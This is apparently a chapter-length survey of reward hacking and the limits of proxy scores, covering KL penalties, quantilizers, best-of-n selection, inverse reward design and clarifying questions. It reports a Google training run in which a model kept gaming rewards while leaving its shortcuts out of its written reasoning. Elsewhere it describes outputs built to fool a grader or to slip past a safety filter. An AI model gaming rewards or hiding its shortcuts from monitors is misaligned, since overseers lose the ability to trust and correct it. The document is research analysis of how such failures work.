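Adding a penalty to the score can also make exploits harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

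Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The model's use of words related to hacking fell by 61% during training, but features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These figures imply that the number of unmentioned hacks grew even faster than their share. For every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 went unmentioned. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end, of which 46 went unmentioned, about four times as many as at the start. The number of mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80, which suggests that the 61% drop in vocabulary overstates the drop in openly discussed shortcuts. This calculation assumes that the solution features are a fair count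 of hacks.

In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that pressure on the reasoning caused the change. A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by leaving out the incriminating words, which takes less change than learning to solve the problem properly. Google cites this case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers who follow that policy lose one way to discourage shortcuts, but they can detect shortcuts more easily by reading the reasoning.

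### What a KL limit guarantees

Limiting the KL divergence from the base generator restricts optimisation without requiring anyone to know where the score is wrong. Wahi derives a bound on how much additional scoring error this allows. Let e(y) be the proxy score minus the true quality of output y, and suppose all these errors lie within an interval of width M. Optimisation changes the average error by

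Σ (p(y) − p₀(y)) · e(y).

Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting the midpoint of the interval from every error leaves this sum unchanged. No error is then larger than M/2 in absolute size, so the change is at most

(M/2) · Σ |p(y) − p₀(y)|.

Half of the sum of absolute differences is the *total variation distance*, the share of probability that has moved from some outputs to others. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, this distance is at most √(KL/2). Therefore

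added scoring error ≤ M · √(KL/2).

The bound guarantees an improvement in quality only if the average proxy score rises by more than M · √(KL/2). With score A in the five-output example, M is 1.0 and best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.57 nats, so the bound allows up to 0.53 of added error. The average score rises by only 0.35, so the bound can't rule out a fall in quality of 0.18, although quality rises by about 0.3.

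The bound reaches M at a KL of 2 nats and is uninformative from there on, because the average error can never change by more than M. Best-of-n reaches 2 nats at about n = 19, and OpenAI's reinforcement learning often reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. The bound also assumes that errors have a limited range, so it doesn't cover unbounded heavy-tailed errors.

The direction of a change can matter more than its size. In another of Wahi's examples, three outputs are equally likely and the score overrates only the second. Moving most of the probability to the first output gives a KL of 0.28 nats and lowers the average error from 0.33 to 0.15. A much smaller move towards the second output, with a KL of 0.013 nats, raises the error to 0.40. Limiting how many words an optimiser may change in a prompt gives no such guarantee, because a single added line can greatly change a model's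 outputs.

### What a KL penalty costs

A KL penalty discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about political questions. The base generator gives a slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Even if the score matches those values exactly, training with a penalty weight of β = 1 raises the probability of the neutral answer to only 23%, for an average value of 1.23.

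Exaggerating the difference between the answers' scores overcomes the generator's tendency to give the slanted answer. With scores of 0 and 3, the neutral answer becomes 69% likely and the average value rises to 1.69. But exaggeration also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the score. If the user actually preferred the slanted answer, the average value would fall from 1.9 without training to 1.77 with the plain score and to 1.31 with the exaggerated one.

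In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured the downside on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained it on GenEval, the object-checking benchmark, and compared several versions after 2,000 steps. HPSv3, which predicts human preference, was not part of the training score.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
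| KL penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The ordinary penalty protected predicted preference and variety, but it reduced the improvement in GenEval by 44%. Longer training might have recovered some of that loss. In a separate object-counting test, accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.77 without a penalty, but only to 0.56 with β = 0.01 and 0.41 with β = 0.04. This pattern fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty acted much like early stopping.

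### Penalising only the suspicious pictures

GARDO is meant to avoid that drawback by applying the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of pictures with the highest suspicion scores. A picture's suspicion score is the share of the current batch it beats on the training score, minus the average share it beats on two other reward models. For example, if the training score is GenEval, a picture that beats 95% of the batch on GenEval but an average of only 30% on the other two models has a suspicion score of 0.65.

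He and colleagues also update the reference model for the KL penalty from time to time, so that the penalty does not keep pulling the generator back to where it started. To preserve variety, they increase the training signal for good pictures that differ from others made for the same prompt, but they don't reward bad pictures for being different.

GARDO matched unpenalised training on GenEval and produced more varied pictures than the untrained generator. With GARDO, a generator trained to write legible text scored 0.92 after 600 steps, compared with 0.93 without a penalty and 0.86 with an ordinary penalty. Its HPSv3 score was 9.75, slightly above the starting level. After training on GenEval, the HPSv3 score was still below the starting level, so some of the damage remained in that case.

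The two extra reward models are also among the measures He and colleagues use to judge the results, so improvements on those two are weaker evidence. HPSv3 does not have this problem. One of the extra models is an aesthetic score, a type of model that scored the distorted picture higher in more than half of Hong and colleagues' pairs. If both extra models give a distorted picture a high score, GARDO has no basis for penalising it.

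### Capping the score

Developers can also limit the score itself. Suppose scores run from 0 to B, and training subtracts β times the KL divergence. The optimised model must do at least as well on this combined objective as the unchanged base generator, which has a KL of zero. Its average score can be at most B higher, so

β · KL ≤ B, which means KL ≤ B/β.

Wang and colleagues prove a bound of this form. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, the divergence cannot exceed 10 nats. Capping the score also removes the heavy tail that would let optimisation reach very high scores with little KL divergence.

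In Wahi's example, capping score A at 0.80 makes outputs c, d and e tie for the top score. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, average quality approaches 0.79 as n grows, instead of falling to 0.10. But the cap lowers quality when the high scores are correct. If c, d and e really had qualities of 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00, best-of-1,000 would average almost 1.00 without the cap but only 0.83 with it, because the cap hides the differences between those outputs.

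Wang and colleagues also derive the best scores within a cap, assuming that the developer knows how much the user values each answer. Answers the user values above a threshold should get B, and those below it should get 0. The threshold is the average value of the optimised model's answers, which was 1.69 in the political example. In their experiments, the method won or tied at least 66% of comparisons on average against each rival, as judged by GPT-4. Because this figure includes ties, it is a weaker result than a 66% win rate.

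### Stopping before the score misleads

If true quality rises and then falls, a developer can stop near the peak. Wahi warns against waiting for the proxy score to level off, since quality may already be falling by then. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, by Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), proposes a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring true quality during training. They designed it for small environments where they could calculate the best behaviour exactly, such as a grid in which an agent has to reach a corner.

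In these environments, each policy corresponds to a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. The policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. We can therefore picture a policy as a point and a reward function as a direction in which to move it. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides.

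When training moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest, both the proxy and true rewards increase at first, provided the point starts inside the shape and the two rewards' directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the point reaches a side of the shape, it has to slide along that side. If the new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, the true reward falls while the proxy still rises. Each further turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, so this risk grows with optimisation.

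The stopping rule follows from these angles. Suppose the developer knows that the true reward's direction is at most θ degrees from the proxy's, and let φ be the angle between the next step and the proxy's direction. The next step is then at most θ + φ degrees from the true reward's direction. It cannot reduce the true reward if

θ + φ ≤ 90°,

so training should stop when this no longer holds.

With θ = 30° and φ = 50°, for example, it is safe to continue. At φ = 65°, the next step could be anywhere from 35 to 95 degrees from the true reward's direction. If the step and the true reward vector both have length 1, the result could be anything from a gain of 0.82 to a loss of 0.09. The rule gives up the possible gain to rule out the loss, so it forgoes a lot of improvement if the proxy is more accurate than the developer assumed.

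Karwowski and colleagues found that true reward dropped in 19.3% of their experiments. They deliberately used proxies ranging from nearly correct to almost unrelated to the true reward, so this percentage does not estimate how often ordinary training fails. A developer working with a language model would have trouble finding θ, because doing so requires knowing how far the score can be from what the user wants.

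### Choosing at random from the top outputs

A *quantilizer* ranks the base generator's outputs by proxy score and picks at random from the top share q, in proportion to the base generator's probabilities, instead of searching for the single best output. *When to use quantilization* gives essentially this definition. Jessica Taylor introduced the idea in a paper for a 2016 workshop. *New paper* (2015), the announcement from MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

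A quantilizer limits the expected harm even if nobody knows what the harm looks like. Let c(y) be the cost of output y, which may be zero but never negative. The quantilizer keeps outputs with a total base probability of q and scales their probabilities up to add to 1. Therefore p(y) is at most p₀(y)/q for every output, and

average cost = Σ p(y) · c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p₀(y) · c(y).

Picking at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the base generator's outputs causes at most 1/q times the expected harm of using the base generator directly. Suppose the base generator writes a program that deletes customer data once in a million attempts. Picking from the top 1% selects such a program at most once in 10,000 attempts, even if all such programs score highly. Picking from the top 10% lowers the limit to once in 100,000.

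*explained simply quantilizers* also emphasises that we can't do better than a quantilizer if all we know about the cost is that the base generator's average is limited. In the worst case, all the cost falls on the output whose probability has grown by the largest factor. So to keep expected cost within 1/q times the base level, no output's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/q. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within this limit by raising the probabilities of the top-scoring outputs by the full factor until they add up to 1.

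Best-of-n satisfies the same kind of bound. It can return an output y only if at least one of its n draws produced y, which happens with probability at most n times p₀(y). Its expected cost is therefore at most n times the base generator's. Best-of-100 has the same cost limit as a quantilizer with q = 1% and is simpler to use. If scores are normally distributed, its average score is only slightly lower, at 2.51 standard deviations above the mean compared with 2.67 for the quantilizer.

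The choice of q is more important. With score A, Wahi's five outputs give these results:

| q | Outputs it can return | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | All five | 0.31 |
| 50% | b, c, d, e | 0.62 |
| 20% | c, d, e | 0.79 |
| 4% | d, e | 0.36 |
| 0.5% | e | 0.10 |

In this example, a quantilizer with q = 20% does better than best-of-n at any n, because it keeps the excellent output c in its original proportion to the overrated ones. But finding that q requires knowing something about true quality. If the score had been perfect, a smaller q would have raised average quality to 0.90, so using q = 20% would have given up some improvement.

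Quantilizers help little when the base generator often makes the mistake in question. *When to use quantilization* assumes that people may forget rare failures when they write a score, but should notice the mistakes they make often. The customer-list example breaks this assumption. The base generator sorts the list 30% of the time, and the bonus for short code puts those programs at the top. With q = 50%, the user gets a sorting program 60% of the time, the most the bound allows, and would have done better with no selection.

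### The dispute over best-of-n

Huang and colleagues argued in 2025 that a more complicated method could get better results than best-of-n from the same samples. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, explain the assumptions behind that result. Huang and colleagues judge methods by their average true quality and assume that the proxy score has a small average squared error on the base generator's outputs. Under these conditions, best-of-n is not optimal, and too large an n causes reward hacking. Huang and colleagues' alternative penalises χ² divergence, which strongly discourages making rare outputs common.

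Sriraman and Block question both measurements. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which output best-of-n picks. They instead measure how often the reward model disagrees with true quality about which of two ordinary outputs is better. They judge the result by its *win rate* against the base generator:

win rate = P(Q(y) > Q(y′)) + ½ · P(Q(y) = Q(y′)),

where y comes from the method and y′ from the base generator. By this measure, best-of-n is optimal if the developer chooses n well, while Huang and colleagues' method can do arbitrarily worse.

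The results are compatible because win rate doesn't measure how bad a failure is. Suppose ordinary outputs have quality 0, and a method returns an output of quality 1 in 99% of cases and a disaster of quality −1,000 in the other 1%. Its win rate is 99%, but its average quality is about −9. Win rate is a reasonable measure for the style of an email, but average quality is more suitable for an agent that can delete files, because it accounts for rare disasters. If each answer is either right or wrong, the two measures rank methods the same way, and Huang and colleagues had also found well-tuned best-of-n optimal in that case.

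Practical results favour best-of-n more than the 2025 theory does. Sriraman and Block report that, in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, well-tuned best-of-n usually gave better answers or needed fewer samples. Yu and colleagues also consider the χ² method too conservative, because it penalises unusual good outputs as much as exploits. Block co-wrote both critiques, so they are not fully independent.

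Best-of-n can still fail when n is too large, and choosing n well requires some information about true quality. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant whose guaranteed win rate does not decline as the number of samples grows. It penalises the amount of probability that exceeds M times the base generator's:

Σ max(0, p(y) − M · p₀(y)).

If this sum is zero, the method is subject to the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 1/M. The developer no longer has to stop at the right n, but still has to choose how much deviation to allow.

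### When selection exploits a safety filter

Many systems discard outputs that a safety model classifies as unsafe, then return the highest-scoring output that remains. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show that choosing the highest-scoring output can favour unsafe outputs that the filter missed. They call it *safety hacking* when an unsafe output passes the filter and is returned.

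Suppose 1% of the base generator's outputs are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe output. Best-of-n returns one of them whenever at least one appears among the samples:

P(unsafe output) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

Suppose 1% of outputs are bad ones that the filter misses and that score higher than all the others. Best-of-n then returns one of them with probability 63% for n = 100 and 99% for n = 500. Even if they make up only one output in 10,000, best-of-10,000 returns one 63% of the time. A filter can therefore look almost perfect on ordinary outputs and still fail when the highest-scoring of many outputs is chosen.

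The example assumes that unsafe outputs get the highest scores, which need not be true. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of returning an unsafe output approaches 1 if high scores are sufficiently more common among unsafe outputs that pass the filter than among safe ones. This could happen if a reward model gives higher scores to detailed answers and the unsafe ones contain more detailed instructions. In their experiments with language models, safety hacking increased mainly because unsafe outputs became more likely to outrank every safe candidate.

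Keeping the selected outputs close to the filtered base generator limits this effect. If κ is the share of unsafe outputs among those that pass the filter, then

P(unsafe output) ≤ κ + √(χ² · κ(1 − κ)).

With κ = 1% and a χ² divergence of 1, the probability of an unsafe output is at most 11%. For best-of-100, χ² is about 49 and the limit is 71%, not far above the 63% in the example. Reducing χ² to zero brings the probability down to 1%, but it also removes any improvement from selection. To get below 1%, the developer needs a better filter or a base generator that produces fewer unsafe outputs. Wachi and colleagues also warn that penalised selection is not always safer than best-of-n, because when the reward model's scores favour safe outputs, the penalty weakens that preference.

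## Treating the request as evidence of what the user wants

Penalties, caps and quantilizers leave the proxy score as the target and only limit how hard the system pursues it. Another proposal is to treat the specification as evidence of what the user wants. If a user's only test is that [1, 1, 2, 3] must become [1, 2, 3], a system can work out which goals might have led the user to write it, then try to satisfy those goals.

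### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives this idea a mathematical form. It assumes that a designer chooses a reward function that works well in the situations they have in mind. The reward function is then good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations but poor evidence of what they want in others.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt rather than grass. She writes a reward for this but doesn't think about lava, because there is none where she expects the robot to work. A robot that takes her reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

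Suppose that each possible objective is a list of weights w, one for each feature of a route, such as the number of grass cells or lava cells it crosses. Alice writes the reward w̃ for a training environment M. The probability that w is what she really wants is then

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · e^(β · w·φ) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees the designer's reward. The list φ contains the average features of the routes that her reward produces in M, so w·φ is how good those routes are if w is her true objective. The constant β reflects her assumed skill, and if β = 0, her reward carries no information about w. Z(w) is the sum of e^(β · w·φ) over all the rewards she could have written, and it prevents an objective from becoming more probable just because every route scores highly under it.

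Alice's reward makes the robot go round the grass. An objective that favours grass gives those routes a low value, so it becomes less probable. But no route in M crosses lava, whichever reward she writes. Changing the lava weight therefore changes neither w·φ nor Z(w), and the probabilities for lava stay as they were. The robot has learned that Alice dislikes grass, and its probabilities reflect that it has learned nothing about lava.

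### Choosing a route under uncertainty

To see what the robot should do with this knowledge, suppose (with invented numbers) that the penalty for crossing dirt is 1 point per cell. There is a 90% chance that the penalty for lava is the same, and a 10% chance that it is 20 points per cell. The short route crosses three dirt cells and one lava cell, and the detour crosses seven dirt cells.

| Route | If lava is like dirt | If lava costs 20 | Expected value | Worst case |
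|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −4 | −23 | −5.9 | −23 |
| Detour | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |

A robot that maximises the expected value still drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning this way is the same as planning with the average weights, so a gamble between 1 and 20 counts the same as a certain cost of 2.9. They instead draw a set of plausible objectives from the posterior and choose the route with the best worst case:

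best route = argmax over routes of ( min over sampled w of w·φ(route) ).

Worst-case planning selects the detour. Maximising expected value would also select it if lava might carry a 50-point penalty, so worst-case planning matters most when the robot's probabilities are unreliable or the designer can't tolerate even a rare disaster.

They tested the method on small simulated maps. The robot avoided most of the lava that a robot taking its reward literally drove into, even when it had no lava detector and saw each cell only as a list of 50 numbers. It did much worse when Alice defined her reward through a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and target. The robot then had to find a reward on the raw numbers that matched the behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, and also estimate how uncertain that reward was. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different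 readings, and the robot went to a target on which both agreed. This resembles penalising disagreement between reward models, except that here the disagreement is between objectives that fit the original design.

Worst-case planning also has a cost, as the paper acknowledges: a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold too.

In the duplicate-removal example, the system may have no safe option. The user's single test fits both the original order and ascending order, and any result for an unsorted list is wrong under at least one of them. Being cautious won't reveal which order the user wants, so the system needs more information.

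### Assistance games

An *assistance game* is a model in which a person and a system share a reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The system therefore has a reason to learn what the person wants as well as to act on it. It can ask, wait to see what the person does next, show options or go ahead. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced one of the two original versions.

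People can behave differently once both sides know that the system is learning. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) studied this in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They found that in the best solutions to larger games, the person acts partly to teach, and the system takes this into account. For example, a user may choose an unordered list as a test case because order matters, and a system that expects teaching can infer this from the choice.

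Solving these games exactly is hard. Earlier experiments mostly used about ten possible goals or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) studies a building task similar to Minecraft with roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. With requests in ordinary language, nobody can list the possible goals.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, therefore use an approximation called REVOIR. A language model proposes a few things the user might want and weighs how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and compares two values:

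value of acting = expected quality of the best action now − its costs + expected value of any later correction

value of asking = expected value of acting once the answer arrives − cost of the question and answer.

The system asks only if the second value is higher.

### When a question is worth asking

We can apply the same comparison to the user who wants duplicates removed. Suppose the system thinks there is a 70% chance that they want the original order, a 20% chance that they want ascending order, and a 10% chance that they want every repeated number removed entirely. A wrong program wastes ten minutes of the user's time, and answering a question takes one minute.

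| Choice | Cost of the question | Expected cost of a wrong program | Total, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the order-keeping program now | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ask "Do you use Windows or a Mac?" | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Ask "Should the result be in ascending order?" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ask "What should [3, 1, 3, 2] become?" | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last question is best because each reading gives a different answer: [3, 1, 2], [1, 2, 3] or [1, 2]. If the user answers no to the question about ascending order, which happens 80% of the time, there is still a one-in-eight chance that they want the repeated numbers gone.

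The question about the computer shows why reducing uncertainty is the wrong aim. If half of users have Windows, the answer provides one bit of information, more than the 0.72 bits from the question about ascending order. But the answer is useless because the program is the same on either computer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make this objection to methods that choose questions by expected information gain.

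For a question that settles the matter completely, the rule is to ask if

chance that the best guess is wrong × cost of a wrong output > cost of the question.

With these figures, the system should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure. If the user can see at a glance that the output is wrong and fix it with a two-minute reply, acting immediately loses only 0.6 minutes on average, so asking isn't worthwhile. It becomes worthwhile if the user might miss the mistake. Suppose they notice it half the time, and an unnoticed mistake wastes 100 minutes. Acting immediately then loses 0.3 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 100), or about 15 minutes, on average.

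Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR adapted to corrections in this way. In one comparison on ambiguous factual questions, it was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total once the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions when given more reasoning effort, and their answers did not consistently improve.

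They also tested REVOIR on household tasks in which a simulated user had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of them, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also beat a system that always asked, by about six percentage points. Examples of other users' preferences contributed to that lead. Without them, REVOIR only matched the system that always asked, though it asked an eleventh as many questions.

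All these calculations need a reasonable estimate of how likely each reading is. A system that estimates this from its own samples may be far too confident, since ten samples often agree on one reading of a vague task. Disagreement between samples is also an unreliable sign that the system should ask the user a question. According to *CONTRA* (2026), coding agents that decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary questions, while a method that asks when sampled programs behave differently asks many unnecessary ones.

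### Coding agents with a client to question

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much asking clarifying questions helps on large software projects. They built 100 tasks from jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client without limit. It then had to write, without further help, software that passed every acceptance test.

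The researchers tested two of the models under three conditions:

| Model | No questions | Questions allowed | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking closed between half and two-thirds of the gap. Some of the benefit may have come from learning technical details the tests required, such as how to start the program and how to format its output. An agent that understood the client's business perfectly could still fail the tests without them. The agents also had instructions to clarify such details, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have asked without being told to.

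GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that could ask questions, passing 67% of the tasks. Li and colleagues also separately quizzed each agent on what the client wanted, and found two problems that asking the client better questions would not have fixed. Depending on the model, agents gave wrong answers on 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had withheld at first but fully explained by the end of the conversation. In another 6% to 8% of all cases, the agent described a requirement correctly but wrote software that failed the tests for it.

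### When asking made the answer worse

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) studied users who leave out goals because they misunderstand the situation. They generated 500 planning problems of five standard kinds, such as stacking blocks and directing planetary rovers. The model received only some of the user's goals, along with a plan the user wrongly believed would work. It had to name all of the user's goals and no others.

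The models never asked questions unless told to. The researchers then had them question another language model that played the user and knew the goals. The table gives the percentage of problems in which a model identified exactly the right goals when the final request was worded the same way.

| Type of problem | Gemma, without and with questions | Qwen, without and with questions |
|---|---|---|
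| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 13, 42 | 19, 27 |
| Childsnack (serving snacks) | 20, 18 | 24, 13 |
| Driverlog (deliveries) | 31, 32 | 39, 31 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 22, 21 | 52, 37 |
| Satellite (taking images) | 4, 8 | 12, 11 |

Gemma improved greatly at stacking blocks and hardly changed elsewhere, while Qwen did worse on four of the five kinds of problem. One reason is that the conversations led the models to add goals the user did not have. The share of Qwen's answers that contained such a goal rose from 11% to 36%.

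The simulated user caused part of the problem. It sometimes recited the whole list of goals, which left the model little to work out, and sometimes gave misleading answers, such as saying that the goals already in the problem file were complete. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of poor questions from that of poor answers, but real users can be unhelpful in both ways too.

### Knowing what is missing

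Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, created 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. For most of them, they knew exactly which missing facts would settle the answer. In the logic problems, a program supplied the value of any fact the model asked for, which removed the problem of unclear replies.

Models judged only 0.6% of the incomplete logic problems to be complete, but when two facts were missing, they underestimated how many were missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked out the right two facts in more than 40% of these problems, or the right three in more than 20% of those missing three. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little. They could solve the logic problems when they had all the facts, so the difficulty was in identifying which facts were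 missing.

Models could usually recover from a bad first question. Those that asked about a useful fact in their second question obtained enough information almost as often as those that started well. Stopping too soon was a larger problem. Models often did better asking the same number of questions over several turns, where each answer could guide the next question, than asking them all at once.

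The order of questions also mattered in the medical problems. For example, whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination comes next. Models that asked in the wrong order gave less accurate answers, even if they eventually learned everything they needed. The main comparisons used GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and smaller models, so systems from late 2026 may do better.

### If the system misunderstands the user

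Inferring a goal from someone's behaviour requires a model of how they behave, and that model can be wrong. Suppose a system thinks there is an 80% chance that a user wants the original order and a 20% chance that they want ascending order. It shows both results, and the user clicks on the ascending one. If the system assumes that users choose correctly 90% of the time, the probability of ascending order rises to 69%. But if this user always clicks on the first option without reading, the click is not evidence of which order they want, and the probability should have stayed at 20%.

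*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives a related example, in which a shopper can't judge the merits of a cheaper package and buys one with flashy packaging. A robot that doesn't account for this will conclude that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the extreme case, a robot that misjudges which options a person had infers the opposite of the true objective. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did much more harm than the irrationality itself.

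Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model of the user can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward, but their proof uses biases constructed to produce that result. They also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. If those assumptions hold, which a developer would have to check, better models of people should lead to better inferences.

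The true objective may also be missing from the ones the system considers. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away because they want it to keep its distance. The robot's possible objectives don't include distance from people, so it interprets the push as a preference about something else. Keeping probabilities over several objectives doesn't help, because the system assumes that one of them is right and only infers which. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) observes that inverse reward design makes the same assumption.

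The 2018 paper proposes learning less from a correction that serves none of the listed objectives well. A coding assistant can do something similar by letting the user reject all of its suggestions. If it offers only [3, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 3], someone who wants [1, 2] has to choose a wrong answer, whereas an open question lets them give the right one. This still depends on the user noticing what is wrong.

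### The cost of the user's attention

People may stop answering if a system asks too much, and more questions don't always produce better results. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details from descriptions of real software problems and let a model question a simulated user before a coding agent began work. They compared the results on 250 problems:

| Questions from | Average number of questions | Problems solved |
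|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| A small model trained to ask | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but with the full description | 0 | 41.6% |

The two questioners are only three problems apart, so the useful result is that the trained model did about as well with 41% fewer questions. Its training rewarded questions about the kinds of information that most affected success, such as error messages, and questions that the user could answer. A user can usually supply an error message but may not know the order in which the software's internal parts run.

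When the researchers left out the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%. They conclude that unanswerable questions make the agent worse. That conclusion is stronger than the results support, because the agent still did slightly better than when it asked nothing, and the share of answerable questions had fallen only from 37% to 34%.

Some systems look elsewhere for missing information instead of asking the user. In *IntentLens*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a user who photographs a dish in a café and asks for something with the same "vibe" but cheaper. Their system studies the picture, the user's past choices and reviews of nearby places before making a recommendation. This takes none of the user's time, but they can't correct a wrong guess before the system acts on it, which is reasonable when choosing lunch but not when making a payment.

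### Users who find out by looking

Asking the user a question helps only if they know the answer. The person who wanted a cosy kitchen had no view on yellow light until they saw it, so asking them about lighting beforehand would have wasted their time. Showing them one kitchen in yellow light and another in white could have settled the matter in seconds.

Yan and Cheng note that people often clarify what they want from an image generator by generating pictures and revising the request in response. In assistance-game terms, each picture is both an attempt to satisfy the user and a way to learn what they want. The pictures therefore need to differ in ways the user might care about, and the highest-scoring samples may not differ in those ways.

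A system also has to account for its user still learning what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a person who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from experience which ones they like, with a robot that can help. In simulations, a robot with the right model of this learning improved the results of all four kinds of imperfect learner. A robot that modelled the person as already knowing what they liked could leave them worse off than having no robot. An image generator could make the same mistake by treating a user's first request for yellow light as a settled preference and continuing to apply it after they have changed their mind.

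The reply is weaker if looking at the pictures *creates* the preference. Yan and Cheng cite evidence that generated content can influence people's creative exploration and decisions. If a user's choice depends on the order in which they see the pictures, there is no fixed goal for the system to discover, and what it shows helps determine what the user ends up wanting. Keeping the earlier pictures on screen at least lets the user go back and choose again.

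## Whether a system should aim at its evaluation

A system that asks good questions gets a better estimate of what the user wants, but it still has to choose an output, usually by rating the possibilities. In late 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that developers should not build systems whose goal is a high rating, however good the rating method is. Turner's critics accepted part of the argument but doubted that systems built without that goal would avoid the same problem.

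### The case against aiming at a rating

Turner describes a system with two parts. An *actor* proposes plans, and a *grader* predicts how well each plan would turn out, for instance how many diamonds it would produce. He calls this *grader optimisation* if the grader's output is the main or only thing the actor pursues. We can set out his argument in four premises:

1. The actor seeks high ratings. Diamonds matter to it only because plans that produce them tend to get high ratings.
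2. The grader overrates some plans. An agent with ten options at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible plans, so a grader that badly overrates only one plan in a trillion still overrates 100 million of them.
3. At least one overrated plan gets a higher rating than any plan that really produces a lot of diamonds.
4. A capable actor can find such a plan, because it can study how the grader works.

The actor will therefore choose a plan that fools the grader. Correcting some of the grader's errors doesn't change this, because the actor has the same reason to look for the rest.

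Turner illustrates the argument with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. In one version, the boy cares only about how his mother would rate his plans. He works hard at first because she rates that highly. But she has a crush on his gym teacher and rates plans slightly higher if they involve spending time near the teacher, so he starts doing that instead. As he gets cleverer, he finds stranger flaws in her judgement, and eventually an argument so persuasive that she would give any plan containing it the highest possible rating.

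The boy exploits errors in how his mother would judge a plan, without tampering with anything. A computer grader can have such errors too, even if nobody can alter it. The images that CLIP rated above real paintings are a simple example.

The third premise is easier to doubt than the second. If ratings cannot exceed 1, a sound plan might reach 1 and no fraudulent plan could beat it. Turner grants this but expects many bad plans to reach 1 as well, and the outcome would then depend on how the actor breaks ties. The fourth premise depends on how capable the actor is compared with the grader. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. These are personal estimates, not based on any experiment.

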